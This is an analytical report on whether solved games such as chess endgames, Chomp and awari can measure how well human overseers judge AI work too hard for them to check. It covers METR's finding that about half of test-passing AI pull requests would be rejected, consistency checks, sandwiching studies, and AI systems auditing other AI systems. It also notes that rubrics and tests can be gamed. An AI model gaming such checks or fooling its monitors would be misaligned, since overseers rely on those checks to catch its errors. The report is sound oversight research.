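| Chess endgame | The pieces on the board and whose turn it is | A complete list, from the rules | Checkmate or a draw | Win, draw or loss, stored in a tablebase |
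| Research claim | What people know so far, only partly written down | No list; anyone may think of a new experiment or objection | None; a later finding can reopen the question | True or false, but unknown |
| Change to a large program | The existing code, which is complete, and its users' needs, which are not | Any edit; far too many to list | The tests run and a maintainer decides, but faults may appear later | Partly testable |
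| Policy recommendation | The state of a society, which the parties may describe differently | No list; people can invent new options | None; the effects continue | Disputed, because people want different things |

Solving a game requires all four elements. Retrograde analysis starts from finished positions, and a research question has none. The program must also check every legal move before it can classify a position as lost, so without a complete list of moves, nobody can show that no better move existed.

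The gap is smaller for the opposite verdict, because one winning move is enough to call a position won. Likewise, a reviewer can refute a general claim with one solid counterexample, or accept a repair that works without knowing whether it is the best one. An overseer therefore loses less in moving from solved games to open-ended tasks if they only have to decide whether a proposal is good enough, rather than whether it is the best.

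The differences in the last column matter more. For the research claim, a right answer exists, but nobody has it. Physicists who accepted the luminiferous aether in 1880 were already wrong, although the field gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues say that this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. Overseers of research therefore have the kind of error rate that the reweighting formula needs, and later generations may be able to calculate part of it.

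For some alignment research, waiting to see whether it worked is itself dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works but may kill the patient, whereas a test in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. A company that wants an AI system to make money can move gradually from safe to direct feedback, starting with a pretend portfolio, then a real one, then a business. Griffin sees no such gradual path for aligning a superintelligent system, because the direct test is to deploy it and see whether a catastrophe follows.

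Code falls in between, since tests can settle part of its value. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, measures how large that part is on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix reported problems in real open-source programs and automated tests grade the fixes. Four maintainers of three such programs reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, without being told who or what had written them. After adjustment for inconsistency among reviewers, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

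The newest model in that study dates from autumn 2025, and METR points out that the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as human programmers normally do. The result is therefore better evidence about tests than about what agents can do. Tests can also reject working code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken. Some of the tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass, whereas a tablebase makes neither kind of mistake.

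Even perfect knowledge of a policy's consequences might not give it a value. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good, and that it makes no sense to call a policy on a social problem correct or false. If a city were considering building 500 flats on a park, an infallible forecaster might predict that local rents would fall by 4 percent and that 2,000 people would lose their nearest green space. A tenant and a neighbour of the park could both believe the forecast and still want opposite things, so more research would not resolve their disagreement.

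Some policy advice can still be marked. If a plan would both raise rents and destroy the park, the tenant and the neighbour can agree that it is a mistake. Rittel and Webber themselves allow talk of optimal solutions under severe qualifications, and fixing a goal in advance would be one such qualification. An overseer of policy advice then has one error rate by the tenant's priorities and another by the neighbour's, and someone has to choose between them before a figure from chess could even be considered. Much of the advice will also contain factual claims, such as the one about rents, which belong with research.

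### Leike's reply: make the research measurable

In January 2026 Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, confirmed part of the sceptics' diagnosis in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). He wrote that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its research on scalable oversight had focused on them for much of 2025. The team did not really know why. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so techniques that work by improving reasoning could not help.

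If the guess is right, the failure may be due more to the labelled tasks than to the techniques. People can most easily label tasks when they see the answer quickly, and further thought may add least on those tasks. Solved games would then have an advantage over ordinary labelled data, because they have exact labels and looking further ahead plainly helps. But a technique that works in chess because looking ahead helps could work less well than expected on any real task where further thought helps less.

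Leike replied that automated alignment research does not have to wait for a solution to hard fuzzy tasks, because much of the research can be made measurable. Researchers can score work on scalable oversight by performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares a strong model trained by a weak supervisor with the same model trained on true labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, the model it trains gets 75 percent, and a model trained on true labels gets 85 percent. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (85 − 60), or 0.6. Anthropic tests the behaviour of finished models with automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike suggests that in other areas researchers could write a rubric, let AI systems optimise against it, and refine it until it becomes hard to cheat.

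These measures let researchers compare methods, but they don't remove the sceptics' difficulty. Calculating PGR requires true labels, both to train the comparison model and to mark the answers. PGR can therefore show that a training method works where the answers are available, but someone still has to argue that it works elsewhere. Automated auditing depends on the AI judge, and anything the judge misses doesn't show up in the score. Leike himself calls automated auditing very imperfect, though the best measure available.

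His stronger reply is to lower the target. He argues that people don't need to align a superintelligence directly if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. They could understand that model's work because it falls within their own expertise. If he is right, people would first hand over research to a model within the human range, and they wouldn't need a measurement from beyond that range until later, when automated researchers could help make one.

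Bowkis and colleagues would not accept that people can reliably judge research just because they understand it, since people devised the theory of the aether and it was wrong. They also worry about how evidence combines. Leike proposes that models could replicate the most interesting findings many times, to gain confidence in them. Suppose each of ten replications has a 20 percent chance of wrongly confirming a false result. If the mistakes are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in ten million cases. If the mistakes all come from one shared assumption, all ten will be wrong in one case out of five. AI systems that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions too, and someone has to judge how many they share. In a solved game, by contrast, the rule for combining values is exact.

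### Evidence without certainty

Critics of animal experiments made an argument of the same form long before anyone applied it to AI. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls it the extrapolator's circle, according to *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. To show that rats are a good model for a chemical's effect on humans, a scientist would seem to need to know that effect already, which would make the rats unnecessary. Yet toxicologists do learn about humans from rats, so the argument can't be right in its strongest form.

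Steel's example is aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but that researchers had not found to cause it in mice. Because giving them to people would have been unethical, researchers compared how each species processes the poison, step by step. Mice were extremely effective at neutralising it at a late stage, but rats and humans were not, and the DNA damage in rats resembled what researchers saw in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans. They needed some facts about humans to reach that conclusion, but they didn't need to know already whether aflatoxins cause cancer in people.

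Similar comparisons are possible for oversight. Nobody can grade a reviewer's verdict on a research plan that is beyond human ability to judge, but an observer can record how long she took, what she checked, and whether she stopped at the first acceptable plan, as many chess players seem to do with moves. If reviewers behave the same way with games and research plans, that is some reason to expect similar mistakes.

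Even without an answer key, disagreement between reviewers sets a minimum for their error rate. METR's maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68 percent. If each change has one right verdict, either the original decision or the new one was wrong in the other 32 percent of cases, so the two rounds had an average error rate of at least 16 percent. The maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks in the new review, which may explain some of the difference. The calculation gives no maximum, because reviewers who agree may all be wrong.

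The analogy with aflatoxins is also weaker than it looks. Steel recommends comparing late stages of a process, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there. In oversight, the last stage is whether the verdict was right, which nobody can observe. The reviewer's habits come earlier, so two reviewers could follow the same steps and still differ in how often those steps lead to the truth.

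How much this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, distinguishes between asking whether an intervention will have some effect in a new population, whether it will have a similar effect, and exactly how large the effect will be. Predicting the exact size requires much stronger assumptions, such as that the causes work in the same way and with the same strength in both populations. The sceptics' argument is therefore a strong objection to carrying over the 0.6 points per move that Salant and Spenkuch measured, but a much weaker objection to expecting that reviewers will make more mistakes on more complicated plans.

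Modest conclusions have their own weakness, which Khosrowi also describes. A study adds little if people already had good grounds for its conclusion. Few people would need data on 24.6 million chess decisions to believe that hard problems cause more errors than easy ones. One way to check whether a study adds anything is to ask whether the opposite result would have changed what anyone expected of the target. If stronger players had made as many errors as weaker ones at every level of difficulty, a manager might reasonably have doubted the value of assigning senior reviewers to hard cases. The chess result on player strength is therefore evidence about oversight, although the manager would still want to know how review differs from chess.

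The sceptics are right that a game can't establish an error rate for work that nobody can mark. That doesn't rule out games as evidence about such work, and Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that it does. They recommend testing oversight methods on substitutes with known answers, such as completed research projects.

Whether uncertain evidence is good enough depends on the decision. A commenter on the online summary by Bowkis and colleagues expects people to discount AI-generated research for its unreliability, treating millions of AI-written papers like thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be lost productivity rather than false confidence. People could discount results from games in the same way. A rough discount is good enough for choosing which oversight method to try next, but not for deciding whether to deploy a system that could cause a catastrophe, because the right discount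 depends on how well the results transfer, and nobody has measured that.

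## The case for using games to test methods and checking the transfer in stages

Solved games can also be used to choose which oversight method to try next, a more modest use than estimating error rates and one that may survive the sceptics' objections. People who take this intermediate view accept that chess can't show how often reviewers misjudge research plans. They use a game to test whether a method, such as a debate between two advisers, helps an overseer at all when conditions favour it.

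A solved game is a favourable setting for testing an oversight method. The rules define success, the overseer can see the whole position, and the experimenter can check every verdict and give her as much practice as she needs. If a method doesn't improve her verdicts there, it probably won't improve them on research plans, where she has none of these advantages. But any improvement in the game may depend on them.

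We can therefore learn more from a method's failure in a game than from its success. Suppose, with invented figures, 20 of 100 proposed methods would work on research. Of those 20, 18 also work in a game, and so do 40 of the 80 that would not work on research.

| Result in the game | Would work on research | Would not work on research | Chance of working on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 18 | 40 | 31% |
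| Fails | 2 | 40 | 5% |

Before the test, each method had a 20 percent chance of working on research. Success in the game raises this to only 31 percent, while failure cuts it to 5 percent. This calculation assumes that nearly every method that works on research also works on a game. If only 10 of the 20 methods that work on research did, the chance would stay at 20 percent whatever the result.

Methods that rely on written reasons could break this assumption. Suppose the overseer checks each reason the adviser gives. The best move in a hard ending may have no reason that fits in a paragraph, which would leave the overseer with nothing to check. The same method might work well on code, because a critic can name an input that crashes the program. Debate has a similar weakness. In some experiments, the judge had to answer questions about a story she couldn't read, and the debaters helped partly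 by quoting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the benefit shrinks when the judge can see the text. Debate may therefore help less in chess, where the judge can already see the whole board.

A method can also fail a test because of the models used. Elasky and colleagues had stronger models answer programming problems and logic puzzles, and weaker models judge the answers as correct or incorrect. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models, depending on the pair and the prompt, but made no measurable difference for two others. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. A laboratory that had tested only those two pairs might have abandoned a method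 that works with other pairs.

### Catching errors without an answer key

Games can also test methods that find errors without an answer key. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) checks whether a model's answers to related questions can all be correct. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 percent chance of surviving the group stage, even someone who can't judge Argentina's chances can tell that at least one forecast is wrong, because a team must survive the group stage to win.

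Write f(x) for the model's answer to question x. A consistency check uses a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between their true answers:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must hold

A single violation proves that the model is wrong somewhere, but doesn't show which answer is wrong.

The researchers first applied this to Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human, which scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table shows how often its score changed when it should have stayed the same or nearly the same.

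| Change to the position | Positions tested | Score moved by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

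Large violations are rare, but a novice could recognise some of them. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance because White could now checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced violations by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke inconsistency found up to nine times as many severe violations as random sampling. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also sometimes failed each kind of check.

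In the second test, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 made forecasts on 380 questions about future events. Each percentage is the share of cases in which the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sporting records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
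| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row isn't comparable with the first two because the researchers took the square root of the difference between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A), which Bayes' rule requires to be equal. A gap of 0.04 between the products therefore counts as 0.2. Fixing one kind of inconsistency did little to fix the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, its violations of the first rule fell to 2.9 percent, but its violations of the rewording rule rose to 17.3 percent.

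The third test was on legal judgement. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, it refused bail at first and then granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. Another model predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed its prediction only in borderline cases. Rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation, but only 7 percent of those of a violation.

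The bail check is the most relevant to policy advice because it doesn't require agreement on the right decision. People who disagree about how strict bail should be can still agree that an extra crime shouldn't help the suspect.

These language models are now several generations old, but newer ones are also inconsistent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, devised ten checks and found that OpenAI's o1-mini failed the one on opposite events more than half the time. They used a stricter standard, counting a total of 110 percent as a failure, so the rates can't be compared with those from 2023. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models on daily share returns and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning against each model's stated odds. One model gave a 40 percent chance to a small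 fall, 38.3 percent to a small rise, and 81.7 percent to one or the other. A bettor who buys a bet that pays one dollar on each of the first two and sells one on the third makes 3.3 cents whatever happens. The average sure profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most coherent model to 20 cents against the least coherent.

Across the fifteen models, Andrews and Sarkar found a strong tendency for more consistent models to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that the relationship depended on the consistency check. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of a rule about conditional probability had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. But on questions drawn from news articles, violations of the rule about opposite events had a correlation of −0.36, so forecasters that broke it more tended to be slightly more accurate.

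Forcing a model's forecasts to be consistent does not reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions and saw no reliable gain in accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, worked with forecasts from GPT-5.1. One of their comparison methods, a language model without special training, removed every violation they measured but increased the error score by 4 percent. Their own method, a model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast, removed 82 to 90 percent of the inconsistency and reduced the error score by 9 percent. Without the reasoning, it reduced the error score by less than 3 percent. Training for accuracy may also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on the outcomes of events made forecasts more consistent, although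 consistency was not a training goal.

A model can also pass these checks by being consistently wrong. An engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks, and a judge who refused everyone bail would pass the bail check. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50 percent satisfies several of their rules. Andrews and Sarkar describe a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 percent. A more likely danger for someone overseeing research is an adviser who reasons carefully from one false assumption, as a nineteenth-century physicist might have reasoned from the existence of the aether. Fluri and colleagues themselves warn that finding no violations does not show that a model is free of errors.

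Researchers could use a solved game to measure how many errors the checks miss. Fluri and colleagues rotated and reflected chess positions with at least eight pieces, just beyond the seven-piece tablebases. In positions with seven or fewer pieces, researchers could count all of an engine's errors about who is winning and see what share the checks catch. They could then test whether that share stays the same for other kinds of task.

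### A test in stages

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that people evaluate a system to predict how it will do outside the evaluation. A staged test would apply this idea to oversight methods. Researchers would try a method on a series of tasks, each less like a solved game than the last. Before each stage, they would write down a prediction based only on the results so far.

| Stage | What marks the overseer's verdict | What this step loses |
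|---|---|---|
| Solved chess endings | A tablebase | (starting point) |
| Full chess | A strong engine with plenty of time | Certainty about the marks |
| Mathematics | A program that checks proofs | A list of options with a value for each |
| Code | Tests that the adviser can't see | Marks that cover everything that matters |
| Research | Experts, or results that came later | Automatic marks, and marks above the human ceiling |

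In full chess, the engine that grades the verdicts will sometimes be wrong. Researchers can reduce its errors by giving it far more time than the advisers had and by dropping positions on which it contradicts itself, but the errors it makes consistently will remain.

In mathematics, researchers can again check some answers with certainty. An overseer could accept or reject an argument written in ordinary language, and the adviser would then try to write it as a formal proof. If the proof passes the checker, the conclusion is true, provided that the formal statement means the same as the ordinary one. If no proof passes, the conclusion may be false, or the adviser may have failed to prove it. A tablebase, by contrast, identifies bad moves as surely as good ones. Researchers also can't calculate the share of options that are errors in mathematics, so they need a new difficulty scale at this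 stage.

Hidden tests for code check only what their writers thought of, so they can pass changes that a maintainer would reject, as METR found. But code has users and purposes, as research and policy do, and a critic can often explain a fault in words. Methods that failed in chess because they need written reasons should be tried again on code.

A prediction has to be narrow enough that it could turn out to be wrong. Suppose debate lowers the share of bad moves accepted by overseers from 30 to 20 percent in solved endgames. The researchers might predict a reduction of 7 to 13 percentage points in full chess and agree that any result outside that range would count as wrong. If they predicted a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 30 points, they would learn almost nothing from being right.

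Predicting when a method will help is more demanding than predicting its average effect, because it includes predicting when the method should fail. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says. They identified this condition from only five pairs of models, and its two parts were always present or absent together, so they couldn't tell which one matters. They hypothesize that the condition also applies to work that is harder to check. Before the next stage, researchers could measure the critics and judges separately and predict which pairs will benefit, including pairs that meet only one part of the condition.

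A missed prediction can still be informative if it shows which part of a finding carries over. When Engels and colleagues moved from Counting-to-21 to their four oversight games, they could reuse the general shape of the curve but had to measure the slopes again. A staged test would probably produce many similar results, where researchers can predict which of two methods is better, and so choose between them, but not how much better it is.

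The record of hits and misses would also show how quickly predictions get worse as the tasks change. But the record would be short, and every stage before research can be marked automatically. Three accurate predictions on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that a prediction about research will be accurate. Researchers need some other way to mark verdicts on research.

### Two substitutes for an oracle

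One substitute is an expert who knows things the overseer doesn't. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the AI model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the result only at the end. If the non-experts fail, researchers improve the method and try again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt for many kinds of task, so that people can eventually use it where no expert could check the result.

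Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, using an answer key in place of experts. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story of about 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to consult. The participants could question a chatbot that was often wrong.

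| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The experiment was small. After the researchers removed one exceptionally strong participant from each group, four people remained for each set of questions. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which nobody could give them in real oversight.

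The gain on the exam questions may not reflect much oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants were right more often when they had questioned the model less. They suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. A rough calculation shows that this could account for the gain. With four options per question, people who score 57.2 percent alone might know 43 percent of the answers and guess the rest. If they instead took the model's answer to every question they didn't know, and it was right 57.2 percent of the time on those too, they would score about 76 percent. The participants scored 75.4. The model was probably weaker on questions that people found hard, so deference may not explain the whole gain. But this strategy doesn't involve catching the model's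 mistakes, and an overseer who used it would approve a stronger model's work more often.

Recchia and colleagues also ran new experiments with binary questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. In the main one, 106 people saw GPT-4's answers and researched them online, and half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. The suggestions didn't help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The models date from 2023 and the methods were simple, so this is weak evidence against sandwiching in general, but it suggests that every such study should compare its method with simply accepting the model's answers. This comparison is easy in a solved game, where researchers can set exactly how often the adviser is wrong.

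More recent work applies the design to tasks without a fixed list of answers. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without software expertise describe a program they want, an AI system builds it, and an independent expert evaluates the result. The test measures how close the non-experts come to what expert supervision would achieve. This is much closer to overseeing research than an exam is, because the overseer can't fully specify what she wants or verify what she gets.

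The other substitute is research that finished after the model's training data ends, so that its outcome is known but isn't in that data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving the model the notes, drafts and code up to some point in the middle of such a project and asking it to continue. An overseer who doesn't know the outcome would then judge the model's proposals. More of these projects are available for older models, because more research has appeared since their training ended.

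To keep outcomes secret when testing forecasts, Yuan and colleagues used only questions from after GPT-5.1's training data and gave the model only news published before each question. For research, the overseer must not know the outcome either, which may exclude the people who know the field best. The marks can also be wrong, because a published result can be wrong and a proposal that differs from what the researchers did may be just as good or better. Published projects probably also involved more tractable problems than abandoned ones.

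Both substitutes cover only work that people have already managed to judge. Solved games and formal proofs include harder work, but only on tasks with a clear criterion of success. Superhuman research is beyond what people have managed to judge and also lacks a clear criterion of success. Researchers can measure each of these difficulties only where the other is absent.

Suppose, for example, that an overseer errs on 10 percent of human-level chess problems, 30 percent of superhuman chess problems and 20 percent of human-level research problems. In chess, the extra difficulty added 20 points to her error rate, which also tripled it. If it adds 20 points in research too, she will err on 40 percent of superhuman research problems, but if it triples the rate, she will err on 60 percent. The three measured rates fit both rules, so we could tell which one holds only by measuring her error rate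 on superhuman research problems.

Researchers could still record a prediction for that fourth rate and check some of the verdicts years later, once people have learned to judge the work. This would slowly extend the test to work that people can't judge today, except where waiting for the answer is dangerous.

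## Does the small size of solved games matter?

The positions in the seven-piece chess tables make up about one in 10³⁰ of all legal chess positions. Critics can object in three ways to drawing lessons about open-ended tasks from so small a set. Open-ended tasks may be harder than anything in the tables, so applying results from the tables to those tasks would mean extrapolating. The solved positions may also be a poor sample of hard problems, since researchers could solve them only because they have few pieces or a convenient structure. And research and policy have no agreed set of states to count, so it may make no sense to call them larger than chess.

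### How much of each game researchers have solved

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) calls a game strongly solved when we know the result of every position that can arise, and weakly solved when we know only the result from the starting position and a practical strategy that secures it. A weak solution takes much less work because, to prove that Black can draw, a program must consider every reply by White but only one good move for Black each time.

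| Game | Possible positions | What researchers have solved |
|---|---|---|
| Counting-to-21 | 22 | Every position |
| Awari | 8.9 × 10¹¹ | Every position |
| Chess with seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | Every position |
| Chess with eight pieces | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | About 1.3 percent of positions |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | The start (a draw) |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | The start (a draw) |
| Full chess | about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | Only endings with few pieces |
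| Go on the full board | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | Only special puzzles |

In *Awari is Solved* (2002), Romein and Bal solved all 889,063,398,406 positions of awari, an African game of sowing and capturing stones. The checkers figure comes from *Checker is solved* (2007). Jonathan Schaeffer, of the checkers project, said in IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* that solving every checkers position would have taken decades. The estimate for full chess comes from Tromp's *John's Chess Playground*.

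Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece chess tables, as revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* announced. The eight-piece tables are partly finished. *Op1*, from the chess site Lichess (February 2026), describes the solved part and says the full set is not expected soon. A contributor to *Tablebase suggestion*, a discussion on the forum TalkChess, expects someone to build the rest eventually and estimates that it would take one or two petabytes of storage.

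Weak solutions are of limited use for testing oversight. They guarantee a result only to a player who follows the solution's strategy, and a player who accepts bad advice has departed from that strategy. Someone would then have to solve the new position before they could judge the next piece of advice.

### Extrapolating beyond the tables

If the target is harder than any solved game, extrapolating a trend is the only way to get the error rate for the reweighting formula. Engines can help test such trends, since they can choose moves in millions of solved positions and a tablebase can grade every move.

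Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero this way on endings with three and four pieces. Haque (2021) also tested it on a sample of 830,716 positions from one five-piece ending. The table shows how often Leela made mistakes when it relied on its neural network alone, and when it also searched ahead by running simulations. In each simulation, Leela follows one line of play and evaluates the position it reaches.

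| Simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.8573% |
| 400 | 0% | 0.0034% | 0.0857% |
| 800 | 0% | 0.0012% | 0.0516% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 0.0004% | 0.0278% |

Suppose we had to predict Leela's error rate with five pieces from its results with three and four. Without search, adding the fourth piece multiplied the error rate by 25. If adding the fifth did the same, the rate would be 5.8 percent, about three times the true figure. With 1,600 simulations, we couldn't calculate a ratio from the smaller games, because Leela made no mistakes with three pieces. Its error rate rose about 70-fold between four and five pieces.

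These rates are still very low, so an engine that searches could probably mark most verdicts correctly in endings slightly larger than the tables cover. More search usually helps, but not always. In one five-piece ending, Leela ranked a winning move highest for the first 36 simulations, then switched to moves that only draw, and did not return to a winning move until it had run more than 80,000 simulations.

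Leela's error rate did not change smoothly with distance to checkmate either. With 400 simulations, Leela made mistakes only in four-piece positions far from mate, but among those, Haque and colleagues found no simple relation between distance and error rate. Without search, it did worst at distances that few positions in the ending have, even when the distance was short. This may be because Leela had seen fewer such positions in training, though the researchers did not count them.

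Awari is a rare case where people could later check an extrapolation. At the 2000 Computer Olympiad, the programs Marvin and Softwari had exact tables for positions with up to 34 of the game's 48 stones, and people expected them to play almost perfectly with more stones on the board too. After solving the game, Romein and Bal found that Marvin had chosen a best move 82 percent of the time and Softwari 87 percent. Some mistakes came as early as the third move, when the programs were still following their prepared openings. Perfect play inside the tables had been a poor guide to play outside them, although most mistakes were small and the programs lost only about a quarter of a stone per move on average.

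Some patterns do hold on larger boards. The mathematicians Tromp and Farnebäck used the ratios between counts on Go boards of similar size to forecast the number of legal positions on the full board. A reply to ThorAvaTahr's *error margins on estimates?* (2009), a thread on a Go website, gives their forecast as 2.08168199382 × 10¹⁷⁰. Tromp calculated the exact number in 2016, as MathWorld records, and every digit of the forecast was right. This worked because a position is legal if every group of stones has an empty point next to it, whatever the size of the board, but good moves in Go do not follow any rule that simple.

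### Why the solved positions are a poor sample

To solve an eight-piece ending, a program normally needs the results of every ending that could follow when a pawn promotes. The partial eight-piece tables avoid most of this work because they cover only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position that is in the older tables.

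Positions with at least one pair of facing pawns make up only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games. This is because every game begins with eight such pairs, and at least one often survives. A sample chosen for convenience can therefore be useful if the convenient feature is also common in practice. Lichess could check how common this feature is in its record of games, but we have no similar record for research plans too hard for people to judge.

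Exact solvers for Go handle only small boards and specially built puzzles. In these puzzles, safe stones separate the areas still in dispute, so the solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared such a solver with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. On 22 hard problems from a book on Go endgames, KataGo found a correct move 73.6 percent of the time with a small search. On 371 positions derived from simplified versions of one of those problems, it succeeded 99.7 percent of the time. Anyone who tested KataGo only on the second set would conclude that it plays these endgames almost perfectly.

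The choice of positions can also hide or exaggerate the effect of size. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested the two engines' networks without search on a wider range of endings. With four pieces on the board, Stockfish's error rate ranged from 0.11 percent in winning positions with a queen against a bishop to 9.6 percent in drawn positions with a queen against a rook.

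An extra piece can make an ending easier. Stockfish chose a wrong move in 3.56 percent of positions where a rook should beat a pawn, but in only 0.26 percent when the stronger side also had a queen. Leela's error rate hardly changed, falling from 1.17 to 1.14 percent.

With all the endings in that study pooled, adding a fifth piece raised Stockfish's error rate from 1.5 to 1.6 percent and Leela's from 0.9 to 1.7 percent. In Haque's data, Leela's error rate without search rose eightfold. The two studies used different versions of Leela, but Haque's five-piece figure also comes from a single ending, queen and rook against queen, chosen partly because it contains positions that people find difficult. The apparent effect of a fifth piece therefore depends heavily on which endings the researchers choose.

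### What one more column does to Chomp

The clearest evidence on size and structure comes from Chomp, a game played on a rectangular grid. Players take turns choosing a square and removing it along with every square below it, to its right, or both. Whoever takes the poisoned top left square loses.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained programs to play Chomp and Connect Four, then checked their moves against exact solvers. The programs followed the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind used to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go. A program of this kind starts with only the rules and plays against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, a search improves on the suggestions, and the network learns from the moves the search selects and the results of the games.

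The Chomp solver gives each position s a value g(s), called its Grundy number:

g(s) = the smallest of 0, 1, 2, … that is not the value of any position one move away

The player to move is losing when g(s) is zero. Otherwise, a winning move is any move to a position whose value is zero.

The researchers recorded a representative game that the program played against itself on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards. The program made the solver's move whenever a winning move existed. On boards with one more column, it failed from the first move. The table covers 60 full games for each row, plus a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

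| Game | Training | Moves that match the solver | Perfect games | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Self-play and solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Self-play and solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
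| Connect Four | Self-play and solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

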